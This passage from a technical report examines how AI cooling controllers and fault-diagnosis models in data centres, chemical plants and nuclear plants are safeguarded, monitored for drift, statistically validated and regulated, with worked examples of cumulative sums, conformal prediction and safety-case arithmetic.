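
Gamble and Gao name eight mechanisms. They describe continuous monitoring, automatic failover, smooth transfer and constant communication in one line each, and give no threshold or test result for any of the eight. The table's last two columns are therefore inferences from short descriptions.

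| Mechanism | Failure it stops | Failure it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping low-confidence actions | A guess about unfamiliar conditions, if the networks disagree | An error that all the networks share |
| Checking actions in the cloud and again on site | A command outside the written limits | Harm for which nobody wrote a limit |
| Continuous monitoring | A gradual move past a limit after commands that each looked acceptable | A violation hidden by a faulty sensor |
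| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Further AI control after a violation | The violation itself |
| Smooth transfer during failover | Damage from an abrupt change of settings | A fault that needs a fast response |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Reliance on old commands after the connection fails | Wrong data sent over a working connection |
| Conventional rules as a backup | Loss of the AI controller | A broken pump or sensor that both controllers need |
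| Human override | An error that an operator notices | An error that looks normal |

The second check, on site, is probably the most valuable. A bug or an intruder could make the cloud software send a dangerous setting, but the local system would still reject it if it fell outside the local limits. However, both checks depend on people writing down the right limits. Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements for their system. They found that facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but had great difficulty listing every rule in advance. If the same people write both lists, they may leave the same rule out of both.

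The failover acts after a violation, whereas a Simplex monitor switches to the backup while it can still prevent one. Operators can compensate by setting the limit low enough to allow for the time between checks and the time the conventional controller needs to respond, as in the tank example. Gamble and Gao do not say how Google sets its limits or what the "neutral state" is.

Changing settings gradually during a failover uses up some of the same time. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes a separate Google controller for the fans and valves on a server floor. The controller limits how far each setting can move in one 30-second step, because large changes may wear out the hardware. If a failover had to move a water setpoint by 6°C at no more than 0.5°C a minute, it would take 12 minutes, and the plant would still be running partly on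 the rejected settings during that time.

Operators can easily leave AI control at any time, but it is harder to know when they should. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) relays a story from a data centre in the American Midwest, where the software puzzled operators by changing the settings during a tornado watch. On closer inspection, the change was right for saving energy in those conditions. An operator who had immediately switched the AI off would have given up only a small energy saving. But after several strange changes turn out well, operators have less reason to question the next one, which is how the complacency described earlier develops.

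### The company's savings figures

Evans and Gao report that the 2016 system cut cooling energy by up to 40% and the site's PUE overhead (the energy used for everything except computing) by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to 1.085 and cut the total electricity bill by about 1.4%.

Gamble and Gao report that under direct control, the energy needed per unit of cooling improved on the plants' past performance by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. This comparison can't fully separate the software's effect from changes in weather, equipment or the operators' own habits. The 30% is not comparable with the earlier 40%, because the measures differ and Google had confined the new system to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings for more safety. It planned to widen the range later.

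Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished. The important omissions for safety are the numbers of violations, failovers and overrides. Even if ten plants had run for nine months without a harmful event, those 7.5 plant-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.4 harmful events per plant per year.

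### Field trials in two other buildings

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, a provider of building management systems, on the chiller plants at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues describe the trials, which used reinforcement learning, a method in which software uses the measured results of its past choices to make better ones. The software chose 12 settings every five minutes.

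The learned controller and Trane's conventional one alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's but better supported, because the trials compared it with a well-tuned controller in the same building and season. The trials took place between the hottest and coldest parts of the year, and the savings shrank when temperature and load were high.

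The researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each change of control to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. That makes sense for measuring energy, but the savings and comparisons therefore exclude the handovers, when a failover would strain the plant most. The daily alternation did keep the conventional controller in regular use, which showed that it still worked.

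Operators had to flip a switch before the learned controller could act. The plant returned to conventional control automatically if the software broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or could find no permissible action, sometimes because the constraints contradicted one another. DeepMind or Trane could also switch the learned controller off by hand, after which Trane had to re-enable it.

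### Good predictions from a useless model

An early model in the trials predicted energy use with low average error but could not tell good settings from bad ones. The conventional controller followed fixed rules, so its records rarely showed what a different setting would have done. The model therefore learned to predict energy use from conditions such as weather and load, and ignored the settings.

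Luo and colleagues exposed this with tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons of cooling, but less at 800 tons. To test whether a model had learned this, they took a record, changed only the number of chillers and checked whether the prediction moved as expected. They collected a few dozen such relationships, and a model's combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying it, ahead of ordinary prediction error.

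Lazic and colleagues had encountered the same problem on the server floor. Cooling cost about 7% less with a model trained on three hours of small, deliberate variations than with one trained on a week of ordinary records.

Developers could test a diagnosis model similarly by lowering the cooling-water flow in a recorded case, adjusting the temperatures to match, and checking that the score for a blockage rises. If the score doesn't rise, the model has not learned to recognize the fault, even if its accuracy is high. A model that passes may still fail in other ways.

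### Drift and a sensor that read too high

Chillers lose efficiency over months as scale and dirt build up, then recover suddenly after cleaning. Temperature sensors drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates them. To keep up with these changes, the software retrained its model every day. It also explored in 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, by choosing among promising actions with a preference for those whose effects were uncertain, to learn from the results. Those actions still had to satisfy the constraints. Losing a little efficiency to gain information is acceptable in an office building, but experiments of this kind would not be justified on a live reaction in a chemical plant.

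The software also learned to work around a bad calibration. The main supply water had an upper limit of 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that the main sensor read as 43°F. The software raised the chiller's setpoint to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to exactly 45°F.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading 2°F too low, though, the water was at 47°F and the fault had let the software exceed the limit. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor brings another risk, because a setpoint of 47°F then produces water at 47°F until the model adapts or the plant switches back. A controller that compensates for a sensor error without reporting it also removes the symptom that would prompt a repair. The residual checks described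 earlier could instead report the 2°F disagreement to the operators.

### Present use

It is unclear whether Google still runs the 2018 system. Google's current data-centre page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, gives an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but doesn't mention AI control of cooling, and neither do the highlights of its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, and describes the Trane evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

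Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls Google's 2016 result the best-known benchmark and warns that reported savings may be a poor guide for other operators' sites. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the research, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment, and that deployed systems have performed worse as conditions changed.

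### How far the case applies to hazardous plants

A cooling failure in a data centre mainly threatens equipment and service. Lazic and colleagues say that overheating lowers computing performance and damages hardware. Google can therefore tolerate small violations and learn from them, which a reactor operator cannot do.

The cooling process is also slow enough for the software to make a decision every five minutes. In the NAMAC test, the fuel would have passed its limit about 43 seconds after the recommendation, long before the cooling software's next decision. Data centres may also be starting to have less time to respond. A Google executive says in Network World's *Q&A* that the company's latest computing systems are all liquid cooled. A chip cooled by a thin stream of liquid probably overheats sooner after a loss of flow than servers in a large room of cold air.

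When the AI fails in a data centre, the cooling plant can usually go back to the rules that have run it for years. A chemical plant in the middle of an upset may not be able to rely on its conventional controller, which may already have failed to contain the fault, so it would also need a trip.

Cooling control is also easier to validate than diagnosis. An energy meter provides feedback on the software's choices all day, whereas the hypothetical plant in the first section has only four abnormal events a year on which to judge a diagnosis. Months of good results from a cooling system therefore can't replace evidence about a diagnosis model.

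Hazardous plants could still copy the local check, the narrow initial range and the manual switch for restoring AI control. The alternating days would also suit advisory software. Regular shifts with the model's display switched off would keep operators practising diagnosis and show whether they could still manage without it.

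## The Tennessee Eastman plant: validating a fault classifier while it runs

A fault classifier is a model that assigns plant data to one fault from a list. It doesn't get steady feedback of the kind that energy readings give cooling software, so between faults engineers have to judge it indirectly, from its inputs and outputs.

The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, is useful for studying these indirect checks because researchers introduce the faults themselves and so know the correct classification in almost every run. They have long used it to compare fault classifiers.

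### The plant and its faults

Downs and Vogel published the simulation in 1993 and based it on a real industrial process. Gases react to form two liquid products, G and H, and give off heat. A condenser cools the mixture leaving the reactor, a separator removes the liquid, a compressor returns leftover gas to the reactor, and a stripper purifies the product.

The usual dataset has 52 variables, recorded every three minutes. Of these, 22 are continuous measurements of flow, pressure, temperature and level. Another 19 come from composition analysers, which give a new result only every 6 to 15 minutes, after a delay of the same length. The other 11 are control outputs, such as valve positions.

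Seven of the 20 faults are sudden changes, such as the loss of a feed, and five are random fluctuations. One is a slow drift in the speed of the reactions, and two are sticking valves. The causes of the remaining five are undisclosed. Each faulty test run lasts 48 hours, and the fault starts eight hours in.

### Good averages and invisible faults

Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, trained three classifiers to name the fault. Two methods based on decision trees were right in 91% and 93% of cases, and a recurrent neural network was right in 98.76%. The researchers used 80% of the data for training and the rest for validation, but they don't say whether data from the same run could appear in both sets. If it did, some of the validation data came from only minutes before or after the training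 data.

A classifier is also no help until something has detected the fault. The same study's best detector was an ensemble of linear regressions, each predicting one variable from all the others. The ensemble raises an alarm when the combined prediction error is too large. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that learns links between sensors. They measured its performance by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty stretch of data scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5.

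| Fault | Ensemble of regressions, accuracy | Graph network, area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4: reactor cooling-water temperature, step | 99.7% | 0.515 |
| 5: condenser cooling-water temperature, step | 99.7% | 0.633 |
| 10: temperature of feed C, random | 66.1% | 0.900 |
| 13: reaction speed, slow drift | 93.3% | 0.918 |
| 3: temperature of feed D, step | Not reported | 0.500 |
| 9: temperature of feed D, random | Not reported | 0.537 |
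| 15: condenser cooling valve, sticking | Not reported | 0.519 |

Researchers widely regard faults 3, 9 and 15 as undetectable and usually leave them out. The graph network averages 0.77 over all 20 faults and 0.82 without those three. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing methods, but the condenser valve could still stick in a plant that installed the classifier. This may do no harm while the valve hardly needs to move, but it might in the next upset.

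The two columns use different measures, so their values are not directly comparable, but the detectors clearly perform poorly on different faults. The graph network's poor result on fault 4 probably comes from its data preparation, which subtracts each variable's average over the last two and a half hours. A valve that has moved to a new position and stayed there therefore soon looks normal again. Engineers need to test the whole chain, including data preparation, and check the result for each fault.

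Automatic control also hides faults. In fault 4, the temperature of the incoming cooling water changes, and no sensor in the dataset measures it. The controller keeps the reactor at its target temperature by changing the flow of cooling water. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found that this flow contributed far more than any other variable to an alarm for this fault. An operator who saw that might suspect the cooling valve, although it was working correctly. When a control output is flagged, it helps to ask what the controller is compensating for.

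*LaplaceDiag* (2026) describes a method designed for faults that the control system conceals. It learns how each valve command normally affects the plant and looks for a change in that effect. In tests on a loss of feed pressure and a sticking cooling valve, it identified the affected control output in 497 of 498 cases. However, each estimate used 19.2 hours of data, so the method is fast enough for planning maintenance but far too slow for responding to an upset.

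### Checks on each reading

These results describe a model at the time of its test. Once it is in use, the simplest check is whether each input is still within the range of the training data. One option in the comparative study was to set limits within three standard deviations of the mean. If readings are normally distributed, a healthy variable is outside these limits 0.27% of the time. With 52 independent variables, at least one would be outside in about 13% of healthy samples, so a plant would need to widen the limits or wait for repeated violations.

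Sensor-health checks detect missing values, readings that jump faster than the process can change, and readings that have stopped moving. Neither these checks nor the range check will catch a meter that drifts slowly within its normal range. Physical residuals like Argonne's can reveal such a drift, but on any one day the drift may be smaller than the noise.

A cumulative sum solves this by adding up small deviations over time:

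Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest residual, measured in standard deviations from its normal average, and k is an allowance for noise. The software raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a limit h. A lasting shift accumulates in S, while noise mostly cancels out.

Suppose k is 0.5, h is 10 and the software checks once a minute. If the residual rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 a minute, and the alarm comes after roughly 20 minutes. False alarms would come about once every 98 days, assuming the noise is independent from minute to minute and follows a bell curve. A limit on single readings with the same false-alarm rate would take about 40 hours to detect this shift.

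The allowance makes the check insensitive to shifts of less than half a standard deviation. The check also needs a second sum to detect a fall, and its alarm doesn't show whether the sensor or the plant has changed.

False-alarm rates that look small add up quickly when a check runs all day. For a check made every minute with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%,

1,440 × 0.001 = 1.44 false alarms a day,

or more than 500 a year. Ten such checks would produce about 14 a day. To get only one false alarm a year from a single check, its rate would have to be about 0.0002%. Waiting for several failures in a row helps, though less than multiplying the probabilities suggests, because one disturbance often affects many consecutive readings.

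### New operating modes and distribution tests

A plant's data can also change because its owner wants to make something different. The Tennessee Eastman plant has six operating modes, which combine three ratios of G to H with either a standard or the maximum production rate. After a switch, the data may fail the range check although nothing is wrong, and the classifier may also give wrong answers. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) reports results for a classifier trained only on modes other than the one it was tested on, which had to choose between 28 faults and the healthy state. It was right 79% of the time on average, but only 67% in mode 2, in which the plant makes mostly H at the standard rate.

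Distribution tests compare a whole batch of recent data with the training data. One common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, starts from a function that scores how similar two samples are:

discrepancy² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If both batches come from the same source, the terms nearly cancel. Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For a single variable that follows a bell curve, it is

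distance = √[(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²]

If the reactor temperature averaged 120.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.3°C in training, and 120.8°C with a standard deviation of 0.9°C last week, the distance is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0°C.

Montesuma, Mulas and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process*, calculated this distance between every pair of modes. Mode 2 was furthest from the others, and classifiers trained on other modes did worst on it. Modes 3 and 6, which both make mostly G, were closest together, and classifiers transferred well between them. The distance therefore roughly indicated where accuracy would fall, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which faults occurred.

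Montesuma and colleagues rescaled each mode's data using that mode's own averages. This made the task easier than it would be in a real plant, where those averages would be available only after the plant had run in the new mode for some time.

A distribution test also can't distinguish a planned change from a fault or a worn pump, so the software needs access to the production schedule. The test can also miss a change in what the data mean. Suppose that after a repair, a small pressure rise that used to be harmless becomes the first symptom of a blockage. Data from normal operation would look the same as before, so the test would keep passing until a blockage occurred that the classifier missed.

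### Faults missing from the training data

To keep a classifier from labeling an unfamiliar fault as a known one, software can calculate an out-of-distribution score, which measures how unusual an input is, and reject inputs that score too high. The simplest score is based on the classifier's confidence, which is often high even for unfamiliar faults.

A better approach is to measure the distance from the training data, taking into account how variables normally move together. The usual formula is the Mahalanobis distance:

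d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The list x holds the new values, μ holds the training averages, and Σ describes how the variables vary, alone and together. Suppose two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. If both are two standard deviations above average, d is 2.1, which is unremarkable. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, d is 8.9. In both cases, each reading would pass a range check set at three standard deviations.

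*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) tested such scores on Tennessee Eastman faults left out of training. On average, six established methods accepted more than half of the unfamiliar samples as something known. This happened mainly because the same fault forms a separate cluster of data in each operating mode, so a single boundary around all its clusters also encloses the empty space between them, where data from an unfamiliar fault can fall.

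Li and colleagues instead gave each fault one centre per mode and measured the distance to the nearest. They converted it into a rejection probability with a Weibull curve, a standard model for extreme values, fitted to the largest distances in the training data:

rejection probability = 1 − exp{−[(d − τ)/λ]^κ}

The values τ, λ and κ set the curve's starting point, width and shape. With invented values of τ = 2, λ = 1.5 and κ = 2, a distance of 3 gives a rejection probability of 36%, and a distance of 5 gives 98%. The paper's method accepted 1.28% of the unfamiliar samples and wrongly rejected 1.12% of the familiar ones.

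These are strong results, but the unfamiliar samples came from only three faults, and the plant ran in the same modes as in training. Difficulty also varied greatly by fault. The older methods reached at least 91% overall accuracy when the missing fault was the loss of feed A, a large disturbance, but as little as 54% when it was fault 20. A plant that tested its rejection method only on dramatic faults would greatly overestimate the method's accuracy. Samples from a healthy plant in a new mode would probably also be far from every centre, so the software would report an unknown fault. If the 1.12% false-rejection rate applied to normal operation with one sample every three minutes, the plant would get about five false rejections a day.

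### Confidence, prediction sets and abstention

Operators often see a percentage next to a diagnosis. A model is calibrated if these percentages match reality, so that diagnoses given with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. To check this, engineers sort past diagnoses into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of diagnoses in the group) × |fraction right − average confidence|

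For example, if a model makes 100 diagnoses at 95% confidence and gets 90 right, and makes another 100 at 70% confidence and gets 75 right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Calculating this error requires knowing the true cause of every event. A low error also doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that ignored its inputs and always assigned each fault a probability equal to its long-run frequency would be perfectly calibrated.

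Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of faults that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method works with any classifier. Bozorgi et al. (2023), in *Learning When to Treat Business Processes*, describe the usual version:

1. Engineers set aside n cases with known causes that the model has not trained on.
2. For each case, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause.
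3. They sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the accepted miss rate.
4. For a new event, the set includes every fault whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 cases and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every fault with a probability of at least 25%.

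| Model's probabilities | Prediction set | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage 90%, sensor fault 6%, others 4% | Blockage | One diagnosis |
| Blockage 45%, sensor fault 40%, others 15% | Blockage, sensor fault | Two candidates |
| No fault above 20% | Empty | No diagnosis |

A set of two likely faults can be more useful than one doubtful answer. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a study of railway equipment, makes this point about technicians, who can check both instead of every possible fault. If the set is large, the software can abstain, an option *From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions* (2024) also describes. In the first section's example, "blockage or sensor fault" would also warn the operator against assuming that the sensor had failed and overriding the trip.

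*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) notes that the guarantee is an average over all events. If common faults make up 95% of events and the sets contain the true fault 98% of the time for these faults, the overall rate can be 95% even though the sets contain the true fault in only 38% of rare events. The guarantee also may not hold for the displayed sets when the model abstains on some events. A 95% guarantee allows five misses in 100 events. If the model abstains on 30 and all five misses are among the other 70, about 7% of the displayed sets are wrong.

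The method also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations is irrelevant (*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2019). The order matters in a plant that drifts, because this year's events differ from those used to set the threshold. A prediction set also cannot contain the right answer when the fault is missing from the list.

### Nuclear accidents that the model has never seen

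The same problem is more serious in nuclear diagnosis, because nobody can list every accident in advance. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (Aseeri, 2026) combined an out-of-distribution score with conformal prediction and tested the result on simulated accidents, with whole accident families left out of training.

A neural network converts each recent window of sensor data into a point, and is trained to place windows from the same accident family close together. The score for a new window depends on how far its point is from the nearest training points. As the accident develops, the software keeps the highest score so far. If that score passes a threshold, the software rejects the event as unknown. Otherwise it names the best-matching accident.

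The threshold comes from calibration runs of known accidents. Aseeri used one score per complete run because overlapping windows from the same accident are nearly identical, and counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. For an accepted miss rate of 1%, the method needs at least 99 calibration runs.

The guarantee limits how often the software rejects a known accident. It doesn't limit how often the software misidentifies an unknown accident as a known one, which is the more dangerous error. The evidence on that error comes from the test with the missing families. In *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) cite an area under the curve of 0.884 for this test, against 0.820 for the Mahalanobis distance. An unknown accident therefore scored higher than a known one about 88% of the time, which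 is useful, but many unknown accidents would still be hard to tell from known ones.

Telling an accident from normal operation was much easier. On the same dataset, Ohemeng and Sheldon's own Mahalanobis test reached 0.9989, detecting 96.6% of accident samples with false alarms on about 1% of normal ones. At the dataset's rate of one sample every ten seconds, that would mean about 85 false alarms a day. The test largely missed small, deliberate changes to sensor readings, so statistical checks can't replace protecting the data against tampering.

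### Tracking attributions over time

Attribution gives engineers another quantity to monitor. When the model is approved, they can record the average share of each variable for each diagnosis, and later compare it with recent averages:

change = ½ × Σ |share now − share at approval|

The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the model relies on entirely different variables. Suppose the cooling-water flow had 50% of the attribution for a blockage, the temperature 30% and the pressure 20%. If the flow now has 20% and the pressure 50%, the change is 0.3, and somebody should find out why the model relies less on the flow.

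A model that isn't retrained treats the same input the same way, so a change in its attributions must come from the data or from randomness in the calculation. The check shows which changes in the data affect the diagnosis, whereas a distribution test might react strongly to a variable that the model ignores. But with few real diagnoses a year, the average attributions would take years to settle. A shift in attribution between two sensors on the same tank also means little, and the profile can stay the same while a faulty sensor misleads the model.

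None of the Tennessee Eastman studies above tracked attributions over months of operation. In the nuclear work, Shin and Lee's second model comes closest, but it judged individual diagnoses on simulated data.

Some internal weights are unsuitable for this. The graph network of Ammar Khodja and colleagues assigns an attention weight to each link between sensors. Only one or two of its 30 strongest links matched any of 22 known physical connections, while ordinary correlation found six. A change in these weights would therefore be hard to interpret, although other researchers have read such weights as a map of the process.

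### Sixty years of evidence

The direct way to validate a classifier is to count its errors. Suppose it makes no misdiagnosis in 300 independent events. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The perfect record shows only that the error rate is below about 1%. A plant with five such events a year would need 60 years to collect that record, and a single error would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Showing even the mediocre rate of 1 in 50 from the first section's calculation would take 149 events without an error, or 30 years. The events must also be independent. *LaplaceDiag*'s 249 correct results for the sticking valve came from running three trained versions on the same 83 recordings, so they count as 83 successes, which show an error rate below about 3.5%.

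Plant staff often don't know whether a diagnosis was right until maintenance opens the equipment weeks later, and sometimes they never find out. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that real pilot plants typically have no labels separating faulty from healthy operation. Suppose a plant records 20 events and confirms the cause of 12, of which the model got 11 right. Its accuracy is 92% on the confirmed events, but anywhere from 55% to 95% on all 20, depending on the other eight. The missing answers are unlikely to be a random sample, since a fault that the model missed and nobody noticed never gets into the records.

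**Simulators** can produce 300 events in a day, including accidents that no plant should experience. Relying on these events assumes that the simulated plant behaves like the real one. Lee, Lee and Kim (2022), in *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning*, call the lack of real plant data the most critical problem in their field. They trained a model on one simulator, tested it on the simulator of a different type of plant as a stand-in for a real one, and report that it diagnosed accidents properly. This is a harder test than training and testing on the same simulator, although two simulators can leave out the same real-world details, such as a badly mounted sensor.

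Pooling data from a fleet shortens the wait. Twenty plants with five events a year each would gather 300 in three years. But pooling assumes that the plants are alike. If the model is wrong 0.5% of the time at 19 plants and 10% of the time at the twentieth, where engineers have replaced the pumps, the fleet's average error rate is still below 1%. Each plant's results should therefore be reported separately as well.

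**Shadow mode** means running the model on live data and recording its output without showing it to operators. Six months of this provide more than 260,000 one-minute checks on real noise, maintenance work and changes of mode, which is enough to measure false alarms well, but the plant would have only two or three events to diagnose in that time.

In shadow mode, people work out the cause of a fault without seeing the model's diagnosis, so it can't bias the labels. If they could see it, it would influence what they looked for. For example, if the display reported a blockage and technicians found some dirt in the pipe, they might record a blockage and stop there, and the model's diagnosis would be counted as correct partly because they had seen it. But a trial in shadow mode can't show how operators would respond to the diagnoses, and six months without a serious fault provides little evidence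 of how the model would perform during one.

### From a failed check to a retrained model

A check is useful only if failing it triggers a response. The hypothetical example below follows a cooling-water flow meter that has started to read too high. The times are illustrative, and a plant would have to set its own.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Log | The cumulative sum for the flow residual passes its limit, and the software saves the data |
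| Warn | The failure lasts ten minutes, and the display marks the flow reading as suspect |
| Abstain | The software gives no diagnosis that depends on the meter |
| Withdraw | After an hour, the whole model goes offline, and operators work from their procedures and alarms |
| Investigate | Engineers compare the meter with a portable one and find the error |
| Retrain | Not needed here, because recalibrating the meter restores the original conditions |
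| Revalidate | Engineers replay recorded faults and confirm that the checks pass again |
| Return to service | A named person approves the restart |

The thresholds affect each other. If a single failed check withdrew the model, 1.44 false alarms a day would keep it offline much of the time. A severe accident may also look unlike anything in the training data, in which case the out-of-distribution checks would probably make the model abstain when operators most want help.

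Investigation comes before retraining because the two possible causes need opposite responses. If the plant has permanently changed, for example because of a new pump, the model needs new data. If a sensor is wrong, it needs repair, because a retrained model would adapt to the error, as the cooling software in the Trane trials did with its chiller sensor. A slowly developing fault is the worst case, because retraining would hide it, as PRO-AID's recalibration could.

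Retraining also voids the earlier evidence, because it was the old model that diagnosed the 300 events without an error. The retrained model can score higher on average and still misdiagnose faults that the old one recognised. Suppose the old model gets 95 of 100 recorded events right and the retrained model gets 96 of the same events right. The retrained model may have fixed four errors and introduced three, one of them on the fault that matters most.

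Replaying old events recovers part of the evidence if engineers kept those events out of the new training data. If they retrained on the 300 events, they no longer have an independent test, and the count starts again from zero. A plant has to decide in advance which of its few real events to train on and which to save for testing. Also, if it retrained every month, no version would be in use long enough to build up its own record.

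A retrained model gives different probabilities, so engineers also need to recalculate its conformal threshold, calibration figures, rejection limits and attribution profile, using data the model has not trained on. If the old version is still fit for use, the new one can then run next to it in shadow mode, and engineers can examine every case in which the two disagree. They should also keep the old weights with their thresholds and test results, so they can restore a tested combination if the new version does worse.

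## What regulators, security agencies and EU law ask for

Whether a plant has to run a routine like this one depends on where it is and what it produces. In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles for AI, and in December 2025 nine security agencies issued guidance for all kinds of infrastructure. Plants are not required to follow either document. The EU's AI Act is law, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 and may not cover many diagnosis models.

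### The nuclear regulators' grid

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems into a grid of four regions by how badly a failure could affect safety or security and how much the system does without a person.

| Region | Effect of a failure | Autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Low | Software suggests changes to office heating |
| 2 | Little or none | High | The same software changes the heating itself |
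| 3 | Significant | Low | AI helps engineers design or maintain safety systems |
| 4 | Significant | High | AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

The regulators give the examples for regions 3 and 4, and the other two are invented.

A control-room diagnosis model seems to belong in region 3, because a wrong diagnosis could matter but a person decides what to do about it. However, regions 3 and 4 differ in whether people can verify the output within a reasonable time, so the same software can change region from one event to another. Operators may have an hour to check a diagnosis of a slow leak. In NAMAC's simulated pump failure, they would have had 43 seconds to read the advice, check it and act. It would be sensible to classify a model by the fastest event in which operators will see its advice, or to hide the advice in events that leave no time to check it.

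The regulators also discuss a company that wants an AI aid for its reactor operators. No standard covers such an aid, so they would expect the company to start from the nearest ones, which cover control rooms, software safety and the classification of safety functions. The company would list the points that do not fit a learned model and must then address each gap. It can use further AI techniques to learn how the model might fail, or add conventional equipment that existing standards fully cover. Conventional equipment is probably easier to justify, since the regulators want technology to be as simple as possible and warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system.

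### A safety case without the model's error rate

Engineers normally estimate each component's probability of failure and combine the estimates, as in the first section's calculation. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote that no method exists to do this for an AI component within a system, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. The safety case may therefore have to rest on the architecture, meaning the equipment and procedures around the AI.

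In practice, engineers can assume that the model is wrong every time it matters and see whether the plant is still safe enough. In the worked sum, the plant had 4 abnormal events a year and a trip that failed 1 time in 1,000. If neither the model nor the operators get any credit, the expected number of harmful events is

4 × 1 × 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.004 a year,

or one in 250 years. Suppose the target is one in 10,000 years. The plant then needs another independent layer, such as a relief valve, that fails no more than 1 time in 40. Nobody has had to estimate the model's error rate.

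The model's error rate can still affect how often harmful events occur, because bad advice can cause upsets. If it caused 6 more upsets a year, the total would be 10, and the same two layers would allow one harmful event in 4,000 years. The architecture therefore also has to limit how often the model can cause upsets and prevent its advice from disabling the trip.

The regulators suggest letting conventional systems set limits on the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output within the limits is safe, it matters much less how the AI produced it. This is fairly simple for a controller, because a separate program can hold a valve between 40% and 70% open whatever the network outputs. A diagnosis has no such range, so the nearest equivalent is a fixed list of actions that the display may recommend, which excludes trip overrides, plus a range check that keeps impossible readings away from the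 model. But an operator who believes a wrong diagnosis can take an action that isn't on the list. The limit on overrides therefore has to be in the plant itself, for example a key switch that needs a second person's approval.

### Is the statement about failure probability still true?

Taken literally, the statement was too strong even in 2024. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on a fixed model's error rate from its record, as in the example of 300 events without a misdiagnosis. But that limit covers only events like those in the record, and a safety case also needs a figure for rare accidents and for the plant as it will be next year. There seems to be no accepted way to derive that figure from the limit.

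Work by Wang and colleagues from the same year shows the difficulty. They calculated a confidence of 79% in NAMAC's advice, but two of the four numbers behind it were their own judgement. *Past Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector*, an April 2025 paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), still described methods for assuring AI in critical nuclear uses as urgently needed, though only in general terms and without discussing failure probabilities.

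The US regulator, the NRC, sounds more relaxed on its website. By November 2026 the site had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most places. The NRC reports that a review published in October 2024 found its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides generally sufficient to accommodate AI, with some areas in need of clarification. That finding is compatible with the joint paper, because rules can cover a technology that nobody yet knows how to measure and leave the applicant to find the evidence.

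### Monitoring, shared errors and the paper's status

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC ask for continuous monitoring of both the AI and the physical plant. They distinguish data drift, in which new data no longer resemble the training data, from model drift, in which the relationships the model learned no longer hold. Testing the input data alone can miss model drift.

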